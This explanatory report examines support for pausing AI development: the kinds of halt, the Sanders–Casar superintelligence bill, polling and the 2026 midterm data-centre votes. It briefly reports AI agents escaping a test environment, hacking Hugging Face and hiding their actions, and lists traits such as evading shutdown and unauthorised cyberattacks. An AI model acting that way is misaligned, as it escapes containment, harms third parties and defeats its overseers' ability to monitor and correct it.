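# What makes policymakers, AI lab leaders and the public willing or unwilling to pause AI development

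## What would an AI pause be, and who would have to agree to it?

An AI pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing artificial intelligence systems above a stated level of capability or computing power. During training, a developer runs vast amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Only a handful of companies, usually called labs, train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A superintelligence ban is a separate proposal, though campaigners often put the two together. It would prohibit building AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, either permanently or until stated conditions are met.

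An open letter called for an AI pause in 2023, and by September 2026 a bill in the US Congress proposed one backed by prison terms. Congress has not passed the bill. Whether anything like it ever takes effect depends on what voters, legislators and lab leaders believe, what they stand to lose, and what their institutions allow them to do.

### Five kinds of halt

People use the word "pause" for five arrangements that have little in common except that something stops.

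The simplest pause is one lab stopping alone. Its chief executive and board can decide this by themselves, provided investors and staff tolerate it. The decision doesn't bind rivals, who can keep training models and may take the lab's customers.

If the labs stopped together, that penalty would disappear. But every leading company would have to join, and each would need some way to check that the others had stopped. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). However, they supported slowing down rather than halting, and a post on X does not bind a company. Competitors who jointly hold back a product may also violate antitrust law, so even a voluntary halt might need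 government approval.

A law that halts training above a threshold does not need the labs' consent. In the United States, it needs a majority in both the House and the Senate and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. An agency then has to determine which labs are above the threshold. Such a law would bind an American lab that had refused to join a voluntary halt, but not a Chinese lab.

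An international moratorium would require agreement among governments, including the United States and China, each of which would want proof that the other was complying. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. The next day, the chief executives of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and asked governments for global safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

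The fifth kind is a halt to building data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI. A county board may be able to impose one locally on its own. Since August 2025, towns and counties in Missouri, Indiana, Georgia, North Carolina and elsewhere have passed temporary bans, and at least 11 states were considering similar policies by the spring of 2026, according to figures from the watchdog group Good Jobs First in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. The bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in March 2026, would pause construction nationally. It would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable protections, including China. A construction halt limits how fast total data centre capacity can grow, but labs could continue to train models in existing data centres.

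Someone can favour one of these and oppose another without contradiction. A farmer who opposes a data centre next door has not expressed a view on superintelligence, and a lab leader who would sign a treaty may still refuse to stop alone.

### From an open letter to a bill

The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter asking all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the March 2026 bill, quotes the letter's demand that the pause be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the labs would not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter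 therefore contained two of the five kinds of halt, a joint one first and a legal one as the fallback. It set GPT-4 as the limit without giving a way to measure whether another model was more powerful, and no leading lab stopped.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, organised a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". These two conditions replaced the earlier six-month period, but the statement did not specify how to judge whether they had been met or who would decide, which leaves open how long the prohibition would last and who could lift it. The signatories also came from well beyond computer science. Transformer's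 *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that they included five Nobel laureates, the former national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, an early supporter of Trump.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that more than a thousand of the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction) took part and tried to hide what they were doing. In response, members of Congress from both parties proposed bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful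 systems. The Frontier Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

That last power is a kind of pause, but under the Frontier Act a lab may carry on unless the government finds a danger. The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced on 3 September would instead have labs stop until the government has rules in place.

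### What the Sanders and Casar bill would do

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, which have different triggers.

The House bill uses computing power to define which systems its pause covers. It applies to any system trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, and the head of a new department would adjust the figure every year. Ten thousand chips, each running perfectly at a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach that threshold in less than twelve days. Such a threshold is attractive because an inspector can estimate the number of operations from the hardware and the time used, before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But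 computing power measures capability only roughly, and a lab that finds a more efficient method can get a stronger model from the same number of operations.

During the pause, no one could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is further training for a narrower purpose), or release one that was not yet on the market. A released model could stay in use, but its maker could not improve it. The pause itself is therefore consistent with Casar's statement to the public that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT".

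The pause has no fixed end date and would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the safety rules that the bill requires. The president would appoint the department's secretary, and a president who disliked the law and left the posts empty would prolong the pause. One who wanted it over could fill the posts quickly and write the lightest rules the law allows. The moratorium in Sanders's data-centre bill would instead continue until Congress passed AI legislation that "expressly terminates" it, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

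The department would have cabinet rank and a board of expert advisers. Companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter and approval before each release, and they would have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, alter it or disable it, as Tom's Guide explained in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The pause would therefore be followed by licensing before release, which Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out.

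The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, not on how much computing power it uses. It covers any system that meets either a performance test or a test of its capacity to destroy or disempower humanity, which includes overthrowing the US government. The sponsors narrowed the performance test during September. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By the day of introduction, their press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". It is harder to argue that a present-day chatbot beats people at most things than that it matches them at a broad range of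 tasks.

The ban also covers systems that show warning signs of superintelligence. The dangerous traits listed in HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong report on the draft, include evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This list gives the bill's critics their best legal point. Del Schlangen argued in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to forbid. The press release partly supports him, since it cites models that hack computers and automate AI research as reasons to act. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so some offending models might be repaired instead of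 scrapped. The number of today's products that survived would then depend heavily on the department's judgement.

The sponsors modelled the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions. Recklessness ordinarily means knowingly disregarding a serious risk, so a prosecutor could prove it without showing that anyone intended to build a superintelligence. Employees who are not decision-makers would face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its charter and assets and have to surrender its technology for destruction, which the press release calls "the corporate death penalty". A final clause would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent anyone from building superintelligence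 abroad. This would make the fourth kind of halt a US aim, but other countries would still have to agree to it.

In November 2026 both bills were still in committee, the House bill in Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill in Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original backers, asked her party to put a pause and a ban first on its agenda. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the new majorities would have to introduce a new one.

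### The reasons for and against

Supporters argue that safety rules must exist before anyone builds a system more capable than people, because the possible loss is so large. If such a system began to act outside human control, nobody could count on getting a second attempt. Supporters point out that labs acknowledge the danger but keep building, which Sanders and Casar attribute to competition and money. Some of the support comes from inside the companies. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". It also carries a statement from Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who called an existential catastrophe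 the most likely outcome on the present course. Supporters also argue, as the 2023 letter did, that unelected technology executives should not make decisions this important.

Opponents reply that a halt would also harm people. If American labs stopped while Chinese labs continued, they argue, the United States would lose income and its military and scientific advantages. Patients would also wait longer for treatments. When Ansari made her appeal, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI-assisted research might save him (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). Other critics doubt that the danger is real. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and he told the United Nations that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution"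 (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Still others accept the risk but oppose the ban, because they think it is too broad or because, as House Speaker Mike Johnson has put it, legislators should not rush.

### Salience, framing and conditional cooperation

People's actions depend on more than which of these arguments they find convincing. Three ideas from research on opinion and cooperation help explain what else influences them.

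Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or decide what to work on, regardless of which side they take. A voter can sincerely want superintelligence outlawed and still decide how to vote based on electricity prices. The November 2026 ballot measures on data centres show an AI issue that did matter to voters, but Tom's Hardware traced the backlash largely to electricity bills, noise and other local burdens.

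A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by how a question or message is worded, when the policy itself is the same. For example, a shopper may buy minced beef labelled "90% lean" but not the same beef labelled "10% fat". Sanders's bill could produce framing effects because people can truthfully describe it as a pause for safety rules or as 20 years in prison for software developers. Trump has directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", arguing that "artificial" sounds fake. If the new usage spreads, some people may hear "a ban on superintelligence" as a ban on all AI.

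Conditional cooperation is willingness to accept a restraint if others accept it too. Two lab leaders have described their positions in similar terms. In January 2026 Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, and in February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes both remarks. Sanders's office had reason to choose the most favorable quotations, but even these include the conditions. Because both men's support depends on what other countries do, an American law, however strict, could meet their conditions only if it led foreign governments to act too.

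## How firm is public support for a pause?

Two polls taken within a week of each other in September 2026 found that 68% and 48% of Americans supported an AI pause. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and the share who think so was almost the same in national polls in February, June and September. Support for a pause is less firm because it depends on how pollsters describe the pause and which alternatives they offer. Few voters ranked AI among their most important issues before the November midterms, but more than half said in an exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

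### The September 2026 polls

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill within days of its announcement. Common Dreams reported the result and named no outside client. Politico commissioned its poll from Public First, a London research firm. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports the American results, and Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, compares them with those from five other countries. CBS News ran its own poll with YouGov (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research organisation, asked about the speed of AI development, not about a pause (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

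| Poll | Dates in September 2026 | Sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Published on the 9th | More than 1,300 likely voters | Whether to support a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First for Politico, in The Blaze and Irtafax | 13th to 15th | 2,064 adults, ±2.2 points | Whether AI is advanced enough and needs a pause, or work on stronger models should continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
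| YouGov and CBS News | 16th to 18th | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 points | How AI development should proceed | Slow down; very few would stop it completely |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24th to 28th | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | Whether AI in the US is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, about 25% right, 8% too slowly |

The Wall Street Journal also polled Americans in September. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, David Krueger (2026) cites the poll as evidence that Americans favour a pause. Krueger is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who campaigns for an indefinite international moratorium.

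The figures marked ± are margins of error. If a pollster repeated a survey many times with new random samples, about 95% of the results would fall within that distance of the true figure. The margin accounts for chance in who ends up in the sample but not for the wording of the question. The 20-point gap between Data for Progress and Politico is far larger than chance would produce.

### Why the results differ

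Data for Progress described a single proposal and asked people whether they supported it. According to Common Dreams, the question covered the pause and the ban but not the 20-year prison terms or the bar on improving AI models already on sale. Respondents who simply wanted the government to do something about AI could express that only by saying yes.

Other pollsters got similar results with similar questions. In the summer of 2025, the survey firm Verasight told 1,509 adults that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure, according to the firm's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, just under two-thirds of adults supported an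 immediate pause until AI is proven safe. All three questions gave the pause a purpose and a point at which it would end. Someone who mainly wants regulation can agree to a pause on those terms without caring much about the pause itself.

Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development because AI is already advanced enough and continuing it because more powerful models will bring large benefits. This wording makes a pause harder to support, because choosing it means giving up those benefits. It also excludes some people who might otherwise want a pause, such as a patient who fears powerful AI but doesn't think today's systems are good enough at medicine. In the same poll, 63% of Americans said there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Even if everyone who chose a pause saw such a risk, at least 15% of adults saw it and did not choose a pause. In each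 of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, 45% to 51% chose a pause, while 31% to 40% wanted development to continue.

In the CBS poll, people could choose a slowdown instead of a stop, and most who wanted a change chose the slowdown. They expected medical and scientific discoveries from AI, and most thought the country had to compete with China. Given only Politico's two options, many of these people might have chosen a pause because it was closer to their view. But a legislator could satisfy someone who wants a slowdown with audits or licences, neither of which requires a lab to stop training.

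The 64% in AP-NORC's poll think AI is developing too fast, but people can think that without having any policy in mind. They can also want something other than a pause, such as retraining for workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control. Supporters and opponents of a pause both claim to share that aim.

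The worry about AI's speed is at least consistent across polls. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of adults held that view in February 2026. YouGov (2026) found 65% in a poll for The Economist at the start of June. The exception is a September poll, reported in Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

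Results by party are less consistent. Among Republicans, 66% said "too quickly" to YouGov in June and 54% said so to AP-NORC in September. Republicans may have moved closer to Trump's position in those months, but two polling firms with different panels can also get results this far apart when opinion hasn't changed. The same firm would have to ask the same question again to show which explanation is right.

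### When regulation is one of the choices

On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between a pause and ordinary safety rules, a choice none of the September polls offered. The institute's paper, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), describes three options. The first was mandatory standards, which would require companies to build safeguards into their most advanced models, including protections against helping people make biological weapons and against escaping human control. The second was no regulation, with users bearing all responsibility for illegal uses. The third was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Although the institute called this a ban, it is close to what others call a pause, because it is temporary and applies above a set level of capability.

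Respondents saw the options in pairs:

- Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%.
- Mandatory standards beat the temporary ban by 66% to 21%.
- The temporary ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

A campaigner could accurately quote the survey as finding that 63% of voters want to halt more powerful AI, and an opponent could accurately quote it as finding that only 21% do. Both answers fit a public that prefers standards to a halt, and a halt to no regulation. The institute read the 63% mainly as a rejection of unregulated AI.

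This matters for the Sanders and Casar bill because Congress has other bills to choose from. A voter who supports the pause when it is the only proposal may prefer the Frontier Act, with its audits, after hearing about both. But the institute's question was not quite fair to the pause, because it presented a pause and standards as alternatives. The Sanders and Casar bill would use a pause to make time for writing standards, so a voter could want both.

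The standards option also offered results nobody would object to, but left out what would happen if a company could not deliver them. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. If no company can show that yet, a law enforcing this standard would halt the work just as a pause would. The 82% figure may overstate support, because people without a firm opinion tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them.

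Opposition to data centres varied in the same way. Voters preferred a ban on local data centres to a data centre without AI rules by 57% to 21%. Support for the identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with job protections for workers and safety, security and transparency rules for its AI systems, and 47% chose the regulated data centre.

### Did more Trump voters support a pause than oppose one?

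In the Politico poll, 44% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 chose a pause and 40% wanted development to continue. If the poll included few Trump voters, this four-point lead could be due to chance.

In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 368 of 1,007 likely voters, or 37%, had voted for Trump (*AI Crosstabs*, 2026). If the same proportion held among Politico's 2,064 respondents, about 754 of them would be Trump voters. The true number is probably lower, because Politico surveyed all adults, including those who don't vote.

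The margin of error for a lead is larger than the one for a single percentage, because each person who moves from one answer to the other changes the lead twice. For two answers to the same question, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is:

√[(0.44 + 0.40 − 0.04²) ÷ 754] ≈ 0.033

The 95% margin of error is about 6.5 points, so the lead among all Trump voters could be anything from 10.5 points in favour of a pause to 2.5 points against it. A four-point lead would exceed sampling error only if the poll included at least about 2,010 Trump voters, nearly everyone Politico interviewed in the United States. Whatever the exact size of the group, Trump voters were split, and the poll doesn't show which side was larger.

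Politico's poll does show that Trump voters were less keen on a pause than Kamala Harris's voters, with 44% choosing one compared with 58%. The margin of error on that 14-point gap is roughly five points if the sample included about 754 Trump voters and 808 Harris voters, the numbers implied by their shares of the June survey. The national lead for a pause, 48% to 31%, is also too large to be chance.

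Data for Progress found far more support among Republicans, 63% of whom backed the bill. Republicans and Trump voters overlap so much that most of the 19-point difference probably comes from how the questions differed.

### Answers made up on the spot

Some of this variation comes from people who had no view until someone asked them. Researchers call their answers non-attitudes. A person who has never thought about pausing AI may not want to seem ignorant, so they look for a hint in the question. They may say yes if it mentions experts who want a pause, or no if it mentions medical benefits. In the poll's percentages, these answers count the same as those from people who have thought about the matter for years.

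Offering a "don't know" option removes some of these answers. About one in six people chose it in Verasight's survey and about one in five in Politico's. Pew's question about speed had a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. Yet the share saying "too quickly" was almost the same as in AP-NORC's poll, where nearly everyone chose one of the three main answers. Uncertain people therefore don't seem to be raising the share who say "too quickly", although the two polls were seven months apart.

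Rewording the question is a stronger test. YouGov had found that around 60% of Americans supported the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter. That year, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked its own sample about the same pause in more neutral terms and included a neutral answer. About half supported the pause and about a quarter opposed it. Support was perhaps ten points lower than in YouGov's poll, so part of the original support did depend on the question. But supporters still outnumbered opponents by about two to one, which would be unlikely if most people had only been responding to cues in YouGov's wording.

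That test compared two groups of people, so it can't show whether individuals hold a settled view. A pollster would have to ask the same people the same question again some months later and count how many change their answer. The steady 63% to 65% for "too quickly" doesn't prove that each person's opinion is steady, because totals can stay the same while many people switch in both directions.

Polls also differ on which age groups worry most. In the institute's survey, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC found more concern about the speed of AI development among people under 30 than among people over 60, and an earlier Fox News poll found more support for slowing development among voters under 30 than among those over 65. Likely voters under 35 may differ from young adults in general, and people can be uneasy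 about AI without thinking it is developing too fast. Still, if young people had a firm opinion about slowing AI down, their position relative to older people should not depend so heavily on the question asked.

### How much does AI matter to voters?

A firm opinion affects elections only if people act on it. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Respondents could call it urgent without ranking it against other issues.

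The Argument, an American magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June to name their two most important issues. AI was named by 6%, though 27% thought it was likely to drive humanity extinct. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, calculated that 25% of all voters expected extinction but did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely to name AI than voters in general.

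Jain's title presents this as indifference, but there are other explanations. People may expect extinction too far in the future to matter in the next election, or think that no candidate could prevent it. Some may have told the pollster that extinction was likely without believing it, which would be another non-attitude. Whichever is true, a legislator who ignored those voters on AI would have lost few of their votes over it.

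By October, NBC News found that 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). A Marquette poll found strong opposition to data centres in Wisconsin, but respondents ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

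The exit polls on 3 November seem to contradict the October figures, but the two are compatible because the questions differed. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. In October, each voter could name only one issue, while in the exit poll a voter could call data centres a major factor and say the same about prices, immigration and corruption. The 56% who called data centres crucial or major therefore include many for whom another issue mattered more.

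CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) has a more direct test. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their community, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so their opposition was not strong enough to change many votes. Reason also cites an analysis in which Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising did worse than those who did not. Its writer, Christian Britschgi, suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats less to gain from the issue. That is plausible, but Democrats may also have run those advertisements in races that were harder to win.

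### The data-centre votes

On the same day, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counted 41 measures, 21 of them in Ohio, and the industry lost all but one. Other trackers counted up to 45. Across the measures, 77% of voters voted against data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Citizens had started more than half of the measures.

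The measures varied widely. Conneaut, Defiance and two other Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while Granville, Piqua, Urbana and others banned them altogether. A Kansas measure prohibited for ten years any data centre using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless residents voted to lift the ban, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Elsewhere, voters limited energy use or required officials to get public approval before a project began. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected compulsory public hearings for large industrial projects but did not endorse a data centre, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

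These results are better evidence of firm opinion than any of the polls on a pause. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community, and in the towns that held votes, a similar share voted against one on a ballot with legal or political consequences. Those towns were not typical, since residents rarely organise a ballot measure unless some of them object. Americans have not voted directly on a pause in AI development, so nobody can check those polls against behaviour.

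### Two readings of the midterms

Krueger argues that the voters wanted a pause on AI itself, not only lower power bills, and that the new Congress should pass one. People who fear losing their jobs to AI, or fear AI in general, may vote against data centres because these are among the few parts of the AI industry that people can see and a town can refuse. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represented voters' fear of being replaced by AI as well as rising energy prices. He and Krueger both campaign on AI risk, but Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute also thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

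The institute's June survey offers some evidence for this reading. Support for a local ban fell by 19 points when the proposed data centre came with AI rules, even though those rules did nothing about electricity, water or noise. People who were worried only about their bills would have had no reason to change their answer. However, some respondents may have chosen the regulated data centre because it sounded like a compromise.

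Others think the votes were about local costs. Voters said they were worried about electricity and water demand, noise and the amount of land data centres take up, according to Trapnell. Betz (2026) also cites electricity costs and local control in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mother Jones that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door. In Ohio, the political researcher Keith Durkin found the same concern about bills and the power grid in cities, suburbs and farming areas, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The measures also fit this explanation better, because they regulated buildings, power and water, and a lab could comply with all of them by training its next model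 in another state.

Candidates' election victories don't settle how firm public support for a pause is. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, unseated the Republican governor of Texas after calling for a moratorium on building data centres. Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, adopted a similar demand and was re-elected. Neither had to support a pause on AI training to take that position. CBS News' *exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) also attributes the Democrats' victory mainly to the economy and disapproval of Trump. Reason's Britschgi, who argues that data centres mattered, agrees that a result so lopsided had more than one cause.

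The local explanation has more direct evidence, because it rests on what voters told organisers and researchers and on what the measures did. But both explanations can be right, since some voters may dislike their electricity bills, others the technology, and many both. NBC's exit poll cannot separate the two because it combined AI and data centres in a single question. The difference matters for Congress because a law that made data centres pay for their own electricity might satisfy voters angry about bills, but it would let the labs carry on training more powerful models.

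## What do policymakers believe about AI risk and about a pause?

Many policymakers say publicly that advanced AI could be dangerous, but few say that labs should stop building it. Nobody appears to have published a survey asking members of Congress, British MPs or EU officials whether they would support a pause, so the number who would accept one in private is unknown. The evidence is surveys on related questions and politicians' public statements, many made since the Hugging Face attack. Politicians also act on what they think voters want, and studies of other issues have found that American politicians and their aides often misjudge public opinion.

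### Surveys of officials

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed 524 local officials in the United States in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). That rise is well above the difference of about six points that chance could produce in samples of this size. A majority of Republican officials came to support regulation, though support remained higher among Democrats.

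Officials warmed quickly to AI regulation between the two waves of the survey, but it doesn't show whether they would support a pause, which was not among the more than a dozen policies it tested. It also can't show what changed their minds. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the obvious explanation, but officials also saw months of news about AI, including warnings from the people who build it. Many felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI.

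The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33% (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). Estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%. The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), says that 33% of respondents expected a loss of control, which does not match the report.

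Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as one killing at least 10 million people, and said how much risk they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI. Among those who answered both questions, 61% estimated a risk equal to or greater than the most they would accept.

Someone whose risk estimate is above their limit has a reason to want a pause, but they could instead want to reduce the risk by other means. The 61% also includes people whose estimate equalled their limit. Most respondents supported prohibiting particular uses of AI. For example, 70% would ban autonomous military action, and 96% said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A lab could comply with both restrictions and still train a more powerful model.

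These respondents are not typical officials, since about 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a superintelligence ban, funded the survey. The timing also matters, because respondents answered after Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model over its hacking abilities, but before the Hugging Face attack became public. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, stresses this timing in Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

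Surveys have asked congressional aides about AI legislation, but apparently not about the danger of AI or a pause. In one published by early February 2026, 57% wanted a combination of federal and state rules and 37% wanted federal rules only, with almost no difference between the parties (HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*). Other surveys asked aides to predict what Congress would do. In November 2025, 25% of 85 senior aides thought it likely that Congress would override state AI rules in 2026 (Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025)). The following April, only 11% thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the current Congress ended (Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026)). Aides may want a law that they expect to fail, but their predictions can help to defeat it, because an aide who expects a bill to fail has little reason to spend a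 member's time on it.

The closest thing to a survey of members of Congress is a database compiled by Anusha Mathur, a journalist at the news site NOTUS. She collected public statements and bills from 256 members, a little under half of Congress, and sorted the members by their attitude to AI. *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* classifies nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats as generally critical. Mathur calls her method subjective, and members who criticise AI companies may be concerned about electricity bills or child safety rather than superintelligence.

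Mathur emailed every member to check how she had classified them, and anxious press officers from Democratic offices called her. She had to move about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed". Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive about AI. Many Democrats apparently wanted to criticise AI companies without looking like opponents of the technology, which makes a pause awkward for them to support.

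The most recent survey of British MPs on AI appears to be from May 2023, when YouGov questioned 108 of them. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% were optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to govern it, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). Britain has since held a general election, and about half of today's MPs were not in that parliament. There seems to be no comparable survey of EU officials.

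### What politicians say about the danger

Public statements are weaker evidence of belief than confidential answers, because politicians choose them with an audience in mind. But they show which positions a politician is prepared to defend. In 2026, American politicians who spoke about the most serious risks mostly held one of three views: the danger is so urgent that labs should stop, the danger is real but audits and shutdown powers can manage it, or the danger is exaggerated.

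Sanders, Casar and Ansari hold the first view. Sanders called on AI chief executives in August to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", though he had said in November 2025 that AI was not inherently bad and that the question was who controlled it. Ansari's public concerns were at first more conventional. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that at a House roundtable in April 2026 she raised the use of AI in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and its effect on the climate. She may already have feared superintelligence then, or the events of the summer may have persuaded her.

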